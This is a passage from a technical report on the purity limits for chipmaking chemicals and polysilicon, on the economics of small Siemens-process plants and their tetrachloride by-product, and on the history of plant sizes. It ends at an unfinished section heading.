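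The table below combines three kinds of limit. The water limits come from ASTM's *Standard Guide for Ultra-Pure Water Used in the Electronics and Semiconductor Industries* (2013). The limits for liquid chemicals are the usual ones for SEMI's five purity grades, according to *From EL to UPSSS*, a guide from the reagent supplier Aladdin. Suppliers commonly match the grades to feature sizes roughly as shown, though the boundaries vary. The dates are approximate, and the last row gives only upper bounds.

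| Feature size | At the leading edge | Smallest harmful particle | Sodium in water | Organic carbon in water | Each metal in liquid chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 µm | Until the mid-1970s | Above 2.5 µm | 5 ppb | 300 ppb | 1,000 ppb (Grade 1) |
| 5 to 1 µm | Mid-1970s to late 1980s | 0.5 to 2.5 µm | 1 ppb | 50 ppb | 1,000 to 10 ppb (Grades 1 and 2) |
| 1 to 0.5 µm | Late 1980s to mid-1990s | 250 to 500 nm | 0.05 ppb | 5 ppb | 10 to 1 ppb (Grades 2 and 3) |
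| 0.35 to 0.25 µm | Mid to late 1990s | 125 to 175 nm | 0.02 ppb | 2 ppb | 1 ppb (Grade 3) |
| 180 to 90 nm | 1999 to 2005 | 45 to 90 nm | 0.005 ppb | 1 ppb | 0.1 ppb (Grade 4) |
| 65 to 32 nm | 2006 to 2011 | 16 to 33 nm | 0.001 ppb | 1 ppb | 0.01 ppb (Grade 5) |
| "5 nm" and below | 2020s | 3 nm | 0.001 ppb or less | 1 ppb or less | 0.01 ppb or less |

The sodium limit falls 5,000-fold from the top of the table to the 65 nm row, and the limit for metals in chemicals falls 100,000-fold. The steepest drop for sodium is 20-fold, at 1 µm. But ASTM first approved its guide in 1990, so the upper rows are later recommendations for large devices and don't show what fabs used in the 1970s.

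The impurity limits for a grade also depend on the chemical. SEMI's *Specification and Guide for Hydrogen Peroxide* covers five grades, which have standard limits and test methods, and one "tier", a guide to a higher purity that some users need. Solvay's *Electronic Wet Chemicals* (2018) gives one supplier's limits. Its Grade 1 peroxide can contain 10 to 100 ppb of most metals but 100 to 2,000 ppb of sodium. The limit for each metal falls to 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 ppb in Grades 2 to 5. Solvay's Grade 2 hydrofluoric acid has the same 10 ppb limit as Grade 2 peroxide, but its Grade 2 phosphoric acid can contain 700 ppb of iron and 3,500 ppb of antimony.

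For the 130 nm node and later, the ITRS also gives limits for gases and precursors. The figures for 65 nm and 22 nm are forecasts from 2001.

| Material and impurity | 130 nm | 65 nm | 22 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water: each critical metal or ion | 20 ppt | 10 ppt | 10 ppt |
| Hydrofluoric acid, peroxide and ammonia: iron and copper, each | 150 ppt | 50 ppt | 40 ppt |
| Hydrochloric and sulfuric acid: all impurities | 1,000 ppt | 1,000 ppt | 1,000 ppt |
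| Nitrogen, oxygen, argon and hydrogen: water, oxygen, carbon dioxide and methane, each | 1 ppb | 0.1 ppb | 0.1 ppb |
| Inert and etching gases: oxygen and water, each | 1,000 ppb | 100 ppb | 50 ppb |
| Precursors for insulating films: metals | 1 ppb | 0.1 ppb | 0.1 ppb |

If only the listed impurities are counted, bulk gases for 130 nm chips have to be purer than 8N, while etching gases can be between 5N and 6N. Earlier fabs that made chips with features of several micrometres could probably use 5N for most gases, but published limits from that period are hard to find.

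### How firm the limits are

Many of these limits reflect what suppliers could achieve, whether or not chips needed it. ITRS acknowledges that its limits on organic carbon are based on the best available technology and that yield data don't necessarily support them. At 130 nm, its limit for each critical metal in water is four times the limit ASTM recommends for sodium. When ASTM added the 65 to 32 nm class, it based the limits on an assessment of which contaminants do harm. It loosened some limits from the previous generation, raising chloride from 0.02 to 0.05 ppb and dissolved oxygen from 3 to 10 ppb.

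IRDS finds little objective evidence that the bulk gases need to be purer than they are, and considers steady purity more important than further improvement. A small producer whose gas misses a published purity limit might therefore still supply a working fab, especially if its purity stays constant.

The limits also depend on how the fab uses a chemical. ITRS assumes that the last cleaning bath is a hot mixture of hydrochloric acid and peroxide, which removes metals. If the last bath is hydrofluoric acid instead, the acid has to be about ten times purer, mainly because of copper. If it is a mixture of ammonia and peroxide, the chemicals have to be about a hundred times purer. A fab with less pure chemicals can choose a sequence of baths that suits them.

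The limits are too loose for some products. IRDS cites suggestions that camera chips need water with concentrations of some metals a hundred to a thousand times lower than the usual specification. Suppliers to the most advanced fabs are also still tightening their targets. In Semiconductor Engineering's *The Race to Parts Per Quadrillion*, an executive at the materials company Brewer Science describes working with impurity levels in parts per trillion and trying to reach a thousandth of that.

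### Silicon relaxes least

The Chinese polysilicon standard GB/T 12963-2022 divides electronic grade into four classes. Brailovsky and colleagues compare these with their own institute's figures for solar grade. The table converts the limits on dopants and carbon from atoms per cubic centimetre to parts by atoms. Donors (phosphorus, arsenic and antimony) add free electrons, and acceptors (boron and aluminium) remove them.

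| Impurity | Special electronic | Electronic 1 | Electronic 2 | Electronic 3 | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors (by atoms) | 30 ppt | 50 ppt | 100 ppt | 300 ppt | 5,000 ppt |
| Acceptors (by atoms) | 10 ppt | 30 ppt | 50 ppt | 100 ppt | 1,000 ppt |
| Carbon (by atoms) | 20 ppb | 50 ppb | 50 ppb | 100 ppb | – |
| Metals in the bulk (by weight) | 0.1 ppb | 0.3 ppb | 0.5 ppb | 2.0 ppb | 1.0 ppb |
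| Metals on the surface (by weight) | 0.1 ppb | 0.5 ppb | 1.0 ppb | 5.0 ppb | 1.0 ppb |

Solar grade is purer than Electronic 3, the lowest electronic class, with respect to metals, but it can contain 17 times as many donor dopants and ten times as many acceptors.

The limits on metals in polysilicon can be loose because it is only the feedstock. If all the metal in Electronic 3 were iron, there would be about 5 × 10¹³ atoms per cubic centimetre, 50 times the amount that cuts the carrier lifetime to 10 microseconds. But when the wafer maker grows a crystal, nearly all the iron stays in the melt. Most of the boron enters the crystal, so the polysilicon producer has to remove it first.

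Older chips also need silicon with no more than a few parts per billion (ppb) of stray dopants. A wafer with a resistivity of 10 ohm-centimetres, an ordinary value for both old and new chips, contains about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ boron atoms per cubic centimetre, or 27 ppb by atoms. To keep the boron concentration within 10% of its target, a wafer maker has to hold stray dopants below about 2.7 ppb. High-voltage devices may need 100 ohm-centimetres, which lowers the limit to about 0.3 ppb. These limits follow from how silicon conducts, so they were the same in the 1950s and 1960s as they are now.

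If solar-grade silicon contained donors at its limit of 5 ppb, they would cancel nearly a fifth of the boron in the 10 ohm-centimetre wafer. Some of the phosphorus would stay in the melt, however, and a crystal grower who knew the donor content could add boron to compensate. Solar-grade silicon might therefore be good enough for simple chips if it varied little from batch to batch.

Early bipolar transistors were also more sensitive to short carrier lifetimes than later ones because they had a thicker base, the middle layer that carriers have to cross before they meet a trap. Crossing takes about W² / 2D, where W is the thickness of the base and D is the diffusion coefficient, about 25 cm²/s. Carriers take 125 nanoseconds to cross a 25 µm base and 0.2 nanoseconds to cross a 1 µm base. With a carrier lifetime of 10 microseconds, traps limit the transistor's gain to about 80 with the 25 µm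 base and about 50,000 with the 1 µm base.

### Whether ordinary reagents were good enough

Current specifications give some support to the idea that a fab making old chips could use ordinary laboratory chemicals. Chemsavers' *Hydrogen Peroxide*, a specification for reagent grade (the American Chemical Society's standard for laboratory work), allows 500 ppb of iron. That is half the usual limit for Grade 1, but five times the most that Solvay allows in its own Grade 1 peroxide. Chemsavers' *Sulfuric Acid*, also reagent grade, allows 200 ppb of iron, the same as Lab Alley's *Sulfuric Acid Semiconductor Grade*.

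The two acids differ more in what the supplier measures. Lab Alley sets limits for copper (100 ppb) and boron (10 ppb), while the reagent acid has no limit for either. Neither of the Chemsavers specifications limits sodium, and the peroxide can leave 20 ppm of unidentified residue when it evaporates. A bottle of either may be clean enough for chipmaking, but the buyer can't tell from the label. SEMI (1995), a standard for potassium hydroxide, says suppliers met chipmakers' needs with products they had analysed more thoroughly, notably for trace elements, so early fabs were paying for better information as well as higher purity.

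Fabs could use acids with hundreds of parts per billion of metals because they rinsed the wafers afterwards in much cleaner water. An estimate of the sodium left on the wafer suggests why this worked. It assumes that a film of liquid one micrometre thick dries on the wafer and that all its sodium enters a 100 nm gate oxide. A liquid with 1 ppm of sodium would then leave 2.6 × 10¹² ions per square centimetre, enough to shift the threshold voltage by up to 12 volts. Water at ASTM's loosest limit for making devices, 5 ppb, would shift it by 0.06 volts at most.

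Reliable yield data from the 1970s would be the best test of how much purity older chips required, but companies rarely published it. By the yield formula, a chip the size of the 4004 still reaches a 30% yield with ten fatal defects per square centimetre, while an 8 cm² chip needs fewer than 0.16. ITRS treats 30% as a normal starting yield for a new generation, even with chemical impurities held to parts per trillion, and projects 80% at maturity. An early fab could therefore be much dirtier than a modern one and still sell chips. Contamination was still a serious problem. The textbook *Microchip Fabrication* describes it as one of the first problems the industry faced and says that cleanrooms borrowed from the space industry proved inadequate for large-scale manufacturing.

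The formula also covers only random defects. A particle ruins one chip, but sodium in a cleaning bath can shift the threshold voltage of every transistor in a batch, however small the chips are. For features of several micrometres, a fab can therefore reasonably use ordinary acids if it tests each batch of acid for sodium and copper, but it can't reasonably use ordinary water or silicon.

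## How the Siemens process works and why recycling sets a size threshold

The Siemens process turns crude silicon into a liquid, distils the liquid, and turns it back into solid silicon. According to Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Production Processes*, the German companies Siemens and Wacker developed it in the 1950s. Most of the world's polysilicon still comes from this process. None of the purifying steps needs a large plant, but size matters more for recycling the by-products, chiefly silicon tetrachloride (STC), because a plant can make 15 kg of STC for each kilogram of silicon. A closed-loop plant recovers and reuses its by-products, while an open-loop plant discards or sells them.

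### From crude silicon to trichlorosilane

The raw material is metallurgical silicon, which smelters make by heating quartz with carbon. It contains 0.5 to 1.5% impurities. The plant grinds it to powder and blows hydrogen chloride (HCl) up through it at about 300°C:

Si + 3HCl → SiHCl₃ + H₂

The product is trichlorosilane (TCS). The rising gas keeps the powder moving like a boiling liquid, an arrangement called a fluidised bed, which helps to carry away the heat of the reaction. Brailovsky and colleagues put the share of silicon that becomes TCS at about 90%. The rest takes up a fourth chlorine atom and becomes STC:

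Si + 4HCl → SiCl₄ + 2H₂

Most of the impurities also react with the HCl, and the resulting compounds leave the reactor with the TCS. The next step separates them.

### Why distillation purifies so well

When a mixture boils, the vapour is richer than the liquid in the components that evaporate most easily. A distillation column repeats this separation many times as the rising vapour condenses and boils again at each level. If TCS is α times as volatile as an impurity, each ideal stage cuts the impurity by a factor of α, and n stages cut it by a factor of αⁿ. Twenty stages with an α of 2 therefore give a millionfold reduction.

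The table gives rough estimates for the main impurities, based on their vapour pressures at 32°C, the boiling point of TCS. The estimates assume an ideal mixture and a column that returns nearly all its condensed vapour, so a real column needs more stages.

| Compound | Boiling point | Ideal stages for a millionfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Iron chloride | Above 300°C | 1 |
| Phosphorus trichloride | 76°C | 9 |
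| Silicon tetrachloride | 57°C | 15 |
| Boron trichloride | 12.5°C | 22 |
| Methyldichlorosilane (carries carbon) | 41°C | About 40 |

Metals are the easiest to remove because their chlorides hardly evaporate at this temperature. Boron and phosphorus are the most troublesome of the elements that change how silicon conducts. Besides the chlorides in the table, they form other compounds, some of which boil closer to TCS. Maurits writes that the designer of an efficient purification system has to consider more than 50 chemical species.

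Boron must also be reduced several millionfold, from the tens of parts per million typical of crude silicon to the roughly 10 parts per trillion allowed by the strictest class in the Chinese standard. Crystal growing removes little of it, because silicon freezing from a melt takes up boron at 80% of the melt's concentration (a segregation coefficient of 0.8, according to *Removal of B from Si by Hf addition*).

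Carbon is harder still to distil out, though chips tolerate much more of it. Hou, Lv and Huang (2026) traced it through a modern Chinese plant in *Study on the Evolution Mechanism of Carbon Impurities in Polysilicon Production*. Carbon dissolved in the crude silicon becomes methyldichlorosilane, which stays with the TCS through the distillation columns and leaves carbon in the finished rods. Six polysilicon samples had 22 to 36 ppb of carbon. If those figures are parts by atoms, the samples would narrowly miss the strictest class.

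Solar-grade plants distil the TCS three times and electronic-grade plants five times, according to Brailovsky and colleagues. The extra passes need more columns, but the columns can be narrow. Making the reference fab's 1.5 tonnes of silicon a year takes at most 3.4 kg of TCS an hour. A column less than 10 cm in diameter could handle that flow if it returned ten parts of condensed vapour for every part it delivered.

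Large plants run their columns on waste heat from the deposition reactors. A small plant without that heat would need about 60 kWh per kilogram of silicon for five passes at the same flow, or 10 kW on average for the reference fab.

Confirming purity may be harder for a small producer than achieving it. *Naturally occurring 32Si and low-background silicon dark matter detectors* (2017) describes a laboratory test for phosphorus in TCS. The chemist adds copper chloride and ethanol, which bind phosphorus trichloride, then lets the TCS evaporate and analyses what remains. The detection limit is 0.02 ppb, which would correspond to about 90 ppt by atoms in the silicon if all the phosphorus and silicon in the liquid ended up in the rods. The test could barely confirm that silicon meets the 100 ppt limit for the Electronic 2 class, and could not confirm the 30 ppt limit for the strictest class.

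### Growing and cleaning the rods

The purified TCS evaporates, mixes with hydrogen and enters a steel vessel that holds thin rods of pure silicon, joined in pairs at the top. An electric current heats the rods to about 1,100°C, and silicon grows on them:

SiHCl₃ + H₂ → Si + 3HCl

Cooling water keeps the vessel wall much cooler than the rods, which prevents silicon dust from forming in the hot gas. Brailovsky and colleagues recommend silver-plated vessels for electronic-grade silicon.

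In one account, the rods grow from about 20 mm across to 150 to 180 mm. Solar-grade rods can grow by 1.9 mm an hour, but electronic-grade rods grow by about 1 mm an hour because they need a smooth, even surface. If these rates are increases in diameter, a rod takes about 130 hours to reach 150 mm at the slower rate and 68 hours at the faster one.

A reactor for the reference fab could be tiny. If it held a single pair of metre-long rods that grew from 10 mm to 100 mm in diameter in 90 hours, each run would yield 36 kg. Producing 1.5 tonnes would then take 42 runs and less than half the year. New starter rods would use only about 1% of the output.

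Workers then break the rods into chunks and etch the surface with nitric and hydrofluoric acid, or with an alkaline mixture. In Brailovsky and colleagues' model, etching removes the outer 20 micrometres, about 1.5% of the weight. Maurits says most of the metal in this kind of polysilicon comes from handling and packaging, and ends up on the surface. Electronic-grade producers therefore work in cleanrooms and pack the chunks in 5 kg bags. Maurits estimates that making electronic grade adds as much as $8 to $12 a kilogram to operating costs.

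### Heat loss and reactor size

The least efficient small reactors in Maurits's figures use 200 kWh per kilogram, at least four times as much as the largest ones. This is because rods at 1,100°C glow brightly, and a cold wall absorbs most of the radiation that reaches it.

For a single rod facing a cold wall, the energy that radiation carries away per kilogram of silicon is:

E = ε × σ × T⁴ / (ρ × g)

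Here ε is the emissivity of silicon (about 0.7), σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, T is the temperature in kelvin, ρ is the density of silicon and g is the rate at which the radius grows. At 1,100°C and 7 micrometres a minute, the result is 144 kWh per kilogram. The rod's thickness cancels out because a thicker rod loses more heat but gains silicon faster in the same proportion. Doubling the growth rate halves the energy needed per kilogram.

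Experiments by Ramos, Filtvedt and colleagues (2015), described in *Deposition reactors for solar grade silicon*, support this estimate. They used a laboratory reactor with one rod 53 cm long, on which silicon grew by 3.4 micrometres a minute at about 1,100°C. The formula gives about 300 kWh per kilogram for these conditions. They report 350 to 400 kWh, which also includes heat carried away by the gas. They attribute the high figure to the single rod, a pressure one-sixth of industry's and a feed with only 2% TCS. A small producer can't avoid having few rods, but it can raise the pressure and the share of TCS.

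Adding rods saves energy because the rods absorb some of each other's radiation. *Disclosing the Polysilicon Deposition Process* (del Coso, del Cañizo and Luque, 2010) calculates that radiation causes about 70% of the heat loss in an industrial reactor. Going from 36 rods to 60 would save 11 kWh per kilogram. More reflective walls would save about 17 kWh, and growing the rods to 20 cm across instead of 14 would save 13 kWh. A small plant can also use reflective walls if the lining doesn't contaminate the silicon. Reactors have kept growing, and pv magazine describes a study of one with 80 rods.

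Chip-grade producers give up some of these savings because, according to Brailovsky and colleagues, they use smaller reactors than solar producers. The paper estimates that electronic-grade deposition uses 66 kWh per kilogram, compared with 35 kWh for solar grade. The first figure is 1.9 times the second, which matches the ratio of growth rates, so the estimate seems to include the effect of slower growth but not of smaller reactors. For the whole plant, the paper estimates 92 to 124 kWh per kilogram of electronic grade, and up to 200 kWh for special products.

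Electricity is a minor concern for the reference fab. Even at 200 kWh per kilogram, depositing 1.5 tonnes a year takes 300 MWh, an average of 34 kW. At the laboratory reactor's 400 kWh per kilogram, the average would be 68 kW, less than half of what it would take to make the fab's wafers from quartz, based on Williams and colleagues' figures.

### Where the by-products come from

If TCS reacted only with hydrogen, each kilogram of silicon would need 4.9 kg of TCS and the only by-product would be HCl. But TCS also decomposes on the hot rods:

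4SiHCl₃ → Si + 3SiCl₄ + 2H₂

Only one silicon atom in four ends up on the rod, and the other three leave as silicon tetrachloride (STC). If all the silicon came from decomposition, each kilogram of silicon would use 19.3 kg of trichlorosilane (TCS) and produce 18.1 kg of STC.

Published figures for TCS use are close to this limit. Maurits gives 20 kg of TCS per kilogram of silicon for a plant that doesn't recover its STC, and *The Power of Renewables* (National Academies, 2010) reports that about 25% of the TCS becomes polysilicon.

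Estimates of STC output vary more. The National Academies give 8 kg per kilogram of silicon, *Silicon Tetrachloride Reclamation in Polysilicon Industry* (Lee, 2010) gives about 15 kg, and *Bifunctional Silica-Supported Ionic Liquid Phase (SILP) Catalysts in Silane Production* gives 18 kg. The amount depends on how much silicon each reaction deposits and how much TCS passes through unreacted. Making the TCS adds 0.14 kg of STC per kilogram of TCS.

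Much of the hydrogen also passes through unused. Brailovsky and colleagues cite one electronic-grade recipe in which four-fifths of the gas molecules entering the reactor are hydrogen. At that ratio, 20 kg of TCS comes with 1.2 kg of hydrogen. A closed-loop plant consumes only about 0.1 kg of hydrogen per kilogram of silicon, according to Maurits.

### How a plant closes the loop

The plant cools and compresses the gas leaving the reactor. TCS and STC condense, while hydrogen and HCl, which boils at −85°C, remain gases. Cold liquid chlorosilane then absorbs the HCl and releases it when heated. The hydrogen goes back to the deposition reactor, and the HCl is reused to make more TCS. Distillation separates the TCS from the STC, so the TCS can go through the deposition reactor again.

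Turning STC back into TCS is harder, and plants do it in two main ways. Thermal conversion heats it with hydrogen to roughly 1,000°C or more:

SiCl₄ + H₂ → SiHCl₃ + HCl

Hydrochlorination adds metallurgical silicon, which takes up some of the chlorine:

3SiCl₄ + 2H₂ + Si → 4SiHCl₃

Hou and colleagues report that hydrochlorination runs at 540 to 560°C and 25 to 35 times atmospheric pressure. Maurits reports yields of 22% for thermal conversion and 26 to 30% for hydrochlorination, so most of the STC has to pass through the reactor again. He estimates that a plant using hydrochlorination costs about 10% less to run than one that makes TCS from HCl and converts the STC separately.

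Hydrochlorination would probably be harder for a small producer than thermal conversion, because it combines hot silicon powder, hydrogen and corrosive vapour in a pressure vessel. Large companies struggled with it too. Lee reports that most new Chinese plants had chosen this process but that the industry lacked people who could keep it running cheaply. An engineer she quotes knew of only one Chinese producer that used its own version, and that company made about 12,000 tonnes a year. Thermal conversion uses more energy but involves only gases, so a small reactor would be simpler to build.

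Recycling also makes the silicon less pure. Hou and colleagues found that recovered hydrogen carries methane back to the reactor, where it adds to the carbon in the rods. An open loop that uses fresh hydrogen would avoid this, so a plant doesn't need to recycle to make pure silicon.

### Silane and fluidised beds

Some producers deposit silicon from silane (SiH₄) instead of TCS. Silane breaks down into silicon and hydrogen, so no chlorine leaves the deposition reactor. But making a molecule of silane from TCS produces three molecules of STC, the same ratio as when TCS decomposes on a rod. This STC forms earlier in the process, where it is easier to collect, but the plant still has to recycle it. Silane also tends to form dust above 500°C. Johannes Bernreuter wrote in Photovoltaics International in 2012 that the classic silane reactor, from the Japanese company Komatsu, keeps each rod in its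 own cooled chamber and grows it by only 0.5 mm an hour. The German company Schmid reached 1 mm an hour in a reactor that could make 180 tonnes a year. Silane rods can reach 11N purity.

In a fluidised bed reactor, silane flows up through tiny silicon seeds at 650 to 700°C, and the seeds grow into granules that workers can remove without stopping the reactor. Ramos and colleagues cite estimates of 4 to 16 kWh per kilogram, a small fraction of the electricity used to grow rods. But the granules rub against the reactor wall and pick up metals unless a costly liner protects them. Bernreuter Research reports that some of the silicon becomes unusable dust, and that scaling up from a laboratory reactor takes much time and money. The method's share of solar-grade output rose from 2% in 2020 to 15% in 2024, according to Brailovsky and colleagues. For a small chip-grade producer, the electricity saved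 would hardly justify the extra risk of contamination.

### What an open loop costs

Maurits puts the cost of making TCS at $1.50 to $2.00 a kilogram. A closed-loop plant that uses 6 kg of TCS per kilogram of silicon therefore spends $9 to $12 on TCS, and an open-loop plant that uses 20 kg spends $30 to $40. The difference is $21 to $28 per kilogram of silicon.

An open-loop plant making 25 tonnes a year uses an extra 350 tonnes of TCS, which costs $0.5 to $0.7 million and leaves the plant mostly as STC. Making the reference fab's 1.5 tonnes this way uses an extra 21 tonnes of TCS, which costs $32,000 to $42,000 a year, or about $3 a wafer. Replacing the lost hydrogen by splitting water would take about another 100 MWh.

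Whether recycling is worth the investment depends on the cost of the recycling equipment. For a 1,000-tonne plant, the table uses a quarter of the $60 million total that Yaws and colleagues estimated in 1985, or $15 million. Doubling this for inflation gives $30 million in 2011 dollars, and the six-tenths rule gives the cost for smaller plants. The quarter is a guess, and the table leaves out the cost of running the equipment.

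| Silicon per year | TCS cost avoided per year | Recycling equipment | Years to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes | $21 to $28 million | $30 million | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| 100 tonnes | $2.1 to $2.8 million | $7.5 million | 2.7 to 3.6 |
| 25 tonnes | $0.5 to $0.7 million | $3.3 million | 5 to 6 |
| 1.5 tonnes | $32,000 to $42,000 | $0.6 million | 14 to 19 |

On these assumptions, recycling is clearly worthwhile for a company with 1,000 tonnes of output, but probably not for one with 1.5 tonnes. Between those sizes, the case for recycling strengthens gradually as output grows. Including the cost of operators and maintenance would raise the break-even output, while including the cost of waste treatment would lower it. The threshold is economic, so a producer below it can still make silicon of full purity. Metkem had to find its own approach to recycling at its 25-tonne-a-year plant in India,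 which the next section describes.

A small plant can also recycle in part. It can condense the chlorosilanes with little more than a refrigerated heat exchanger, then recover the unreacted TCS in a distillation column. The plant would discard only the STC and HCl, and would not need the expensive converter.

### What to do with the tetrachloride

STC is dangerous to leave lying about because it reacts with moisture in the air and gives off HCl. A plant can carry out the same reaction under control, in water, and neutralise the acid with lime:

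SiCl₄ + 2H₂O → SiO₂ + 4HCl

4HCl + 2Ca(OH)₂ → 2CaCl₂ + 4H₂O

Neutralising 350 tonnes of STC takes about 305 tonnes of lime. At an assumed $200 a tonne, the lime costs $61,000 a year, or $2.40 per kilogram of silicon, about a tenth of what the plant loses by not recycling. The reaction leaves 124 tonnes of silica and 460 tonnes of calcium chloride, a fairly harmless salt that the plant must still dispose of. The reference fab's supplier would treat 58 kg of STC a day, which a small scrubber could handle. The process also needs trained staff and acid-resistant equipment, but not a large plant.

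Selling the STC is better where there is a buyer. Burning it with hydrogen and oxygen makes fumed silica, a fine powder that thickens paints and sealants, and releases HCl that can be reused to make TCS. Reacting it with ethanol makes ethyl silicate, which is used in coatings and moulds. Silicone makers also use some STC, and optical fibre makers widely use it to produce the glass blanks from which they draw the fibre (*Hydrogen-free low-temperature silica for next generation integrated photonics*, 2023).

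These markets can absorb a small plant's STC much more easily than a national industry's. In 2010 Yi Zhengyi, the general manager of a polysilicon producer in Sichuan, told Lee that China's polysilicon production that year would generate 400,000 to 600,000 tonnes of STC. The market for ordinary fumed silica was already saturated, and some companies had been giving their STC away and paying for the transport. A 25-tonne plant near other chemical companies would have less than a thousandth of China's total to sell. An isolated plant would have no buyers and would have to neutralise or recycle its STC.

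The STC can also serve as a source of silicon. *CFD Modelling and Sensitivity-Guided Design of Silicon Filament CVD Reactors* (2025) models a reactor that deposits silicon on hot filaments directly from STC and hydrogen:

SiCl₄ + 2H₂ → Si + 4HCl

A small plant could in principle run its leftover STC through a second reactor of this kind to get more silicon, with HCl as the main by-product. STC is less reactive than TCS, so the silicon would probably take more time and electricity to grow.

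### Dumping in China

Despite these options, some producers dumped their STC. The best-known account is *Solar Energy Firms Leave Waste Behind in China*, a March 2008 Washington Post report by Ariana Eunjung Cha, republished by CorpWatch. Villagers in Henan province told her that trucks from a nearby polysilicon plant, Luoyang Zhonggui, had been dumping a bubbling white liquid beside their fields almost every day for nine months. The plant had made less than 300 tonnes of polysilicon in 2007. A laboratory that tested soil there for the newspaper found high concentrations of chlorine and hydrochloric acid. Other Chinese plants were storing STC in drums until they could find a way to dispose of it.

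The company denied dumping large amounts of waste in a residential area and said it treated what it released. Rhone Resch, then head of the American solar trade association, also questioned parts of the report. He told Solar Industry that Suntech, the solar company Cha named as a key customer, required its suppliers in writing to recycle their waste or dispose of it safely. The soil test is stronger evidence than a contract clause, which doesn't show what a supplier did.

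At the prices of the time, a producer could have treated all its waste and still made a large profit, so the dumping doesn't show that small plants couldn't afford treatment. Shi Jun, who ran a polysilicon research company in Shanghai, told Cha that silicon cost about $84.50 a kilogram to make with proper environmental protection, and that Chinese companies were making it for $21 to $56. The market price was then about $300, and China Chemical Reporter's *2012* (2013) says it reached nearly $500 that year. Companies were in a hurry, however. A consultant told Cha that many Chinese companies were trying to get new plants running properly in a year or less, when it normally takes two.

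Open loops became unaffordable when the price of polysilicon fell. According to Lee, it was about $50 a kilogram by 2010, while production cost about $35 at large Chinese plants and $70 to $100 at the many small ones, most of which had to stop production. Lee attributes the small plants' higher costs to their failure to recycle STC. Maurits's figures suggest that this explains about half of the gap, because an open loop adds $21 to $28 a kilogram and the gap is $35 to $65. Electricity explains some of the rest. Bernreuter wrote that China's "mini plants" used more than 300 kWh per kilogram. If that is 200 kWh more than a good plant would use, it adds $8 to $14 a kilogram at the Chinese electricity prices Maurits gives.

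### China's entry rules

On 31 December 2010, three Chinese government bodies issued *多晶硅行业准入条件* (2010), or "Entry Conditions for the Polysilicon Industry". The conditions set minimum plant sizes, recovery rates and limits on electricity use.

| Requirement | Solar grade | Semiconductor grade |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capacity | 3,000 tonnes a year for each phase | 1,000 tonnes a year |
| Electricity for deposition, per kg | Under 80 kWh, falling to 60 kWh by the end of 2011 | Under 100 kWh, or 120 kWh for float-zone crystals |
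| STC recovered from the off-gas | At least 98.5% | At least 98.5% |
| HCl and hydrogen recovered | At least 99% each | At least 99% each |

Solar-grade lines that used more than 200 kWh per kilogram in total had to close by the end of 2011. The conditions also stopped most approvals of new plants until the government revised its list of projects that need permission.

A minimum of 1,000 tonnes would exclude any plant built for a small fab, since that is enough for more than 600 reference fabs. But the minimum is poor evidence that smaller plants can't recycle. The government also wanted to prevent excess capacity and duplicate construction, and a size limit helps with both whether or not small plants can recycle. It required the same recovery rates from a 1,000-tonne semiconductor plant as from a solar plant three times as large. If recycling had been its only concern, it could have set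 those rates without a minimum size.

The government kept the 3,000-tonne minimum for solar-grade projects when it replaced the conditions with *光伏制造行业规范条件* (2013), a set of standards for the whole solar industry. By its own terms, the 2021 version is guidance and is not binding in project approvals. By then, solar producers needed plants much larger than the 3,000-tonne minimum to compete. Polysilicon prices had already fallen to $15 a kilogram in 2012, less than an open-loop plant would spend on TCS alone.

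## What small polysilicon plants have achieved

In 1959 the German company Wacker made 530 kg of polysilicon, about a third of what the reference fab would need in a year. By 1969 it was making 60 tonnes a year, enough for 40 such fabs. The early work was simple, according to Wacker Chemie's company history, *People • Markets • Chemistry* (2014). In 1961 crystal growers at Burghausen in Bavaria pulled 700 g of crystal a month from crucibles the size of small coffee cups. Later in the decade, workers still gave finished wafers their last cleaning with acetone-soaked cloths.

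Wacker's first rods, in 1955, had one foreign atom for every 10 million atoms of silicon, a purity of 7N. Chipmakers now ask for 11N, which is 10,000 times stricter. In 1959 Wacker added a float-zone plant, which purifies a finished rod further by melting it a short length at a time.

Working at this scale was expensive. Although Wacker charged several thousand marks a kilogram, its silicon department spent more than it earned in some years, so the company discussed closing it. But the department had help from the rest of the Burghausen site, which already made hydrogen chloride for its plastics and solvents. Research on related silicon compounds had also led to a source of pure trichlorosilane.

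### How solar demand changed plant sizes

Plants that served only chipmakers stayed fairly small for decades. Maurits sets the threshold for a large plant before 1999 at 2,500 tonnes a year. In 2004, according to Bernreuter Research, the world had eleven polysilicon plants with a combined capacity of 29,150 tonnes, an average of 2,650. The smallest was Emei's, at 100 tonnes.

Chipmakers now use about 33,500 tonnes of polysilicon a year, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's forecast for 2025. The eleven plants of 2004 could meet 87% of that demand at their 2004 size. Nearly all the growth since then has served solar companies, which had come to need more silicon than the chip industry's scrap could supply. The spot price rose from $28 a kilogram in 2003 to almost $300 by August 2006, and dozens of companies entered the business.

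Even the Chinese companies that now dominate the industry started small. GCL opened with 1,500 tonnes of capacity in 2007, Tongwei with 1,000 tonnes in 2008 and Xinte with 1,500 tonnes in 2009. By 2026, the recommended capacity for a new plant was more than 25,000 tonnes a year, according to TaiyangNews' *Energy And Scale Reshape Polysilicon Manufacturing*. GCL expands by adding identical units, but each of its fluidised bed reactors makes more than 5,000 tonnes a year.

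| Year | Plant | Tonnes a year | Reference fabs it could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Wacker (output) | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 1969 | Wacker (output) | 60 | 40 |
| Before 1999 | A "large" plant | 2,500 | 1,700 |
| 2004 | Emei | 100 | 67 |
| 2004 | Average of eleven plants | 2,650 | 1,800 |
| 2008 | Tongwei's first plant | 1,000 | 670 |
| 2026 | Recommended minimum for a new plant | 25,000 | 17,000 |
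| 2026 | Average of Tongwei's three sites | 303,000 | 200,000 |

Some electronic-grade silicon comes from very large plants, partly because of changes in the solar market. Wacker's 20,000-tonne plant in Tennessee opened in 2016 and at first sold solar grade to customers outside China. After most of those customers disappeared, it switched mainly to electronic grade. Two Japanese producers, Tokuyama and Mitsubishi, still concentrate on electronic grade, so a company can apparently stay in business without large solar sales.

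### The American pilot units

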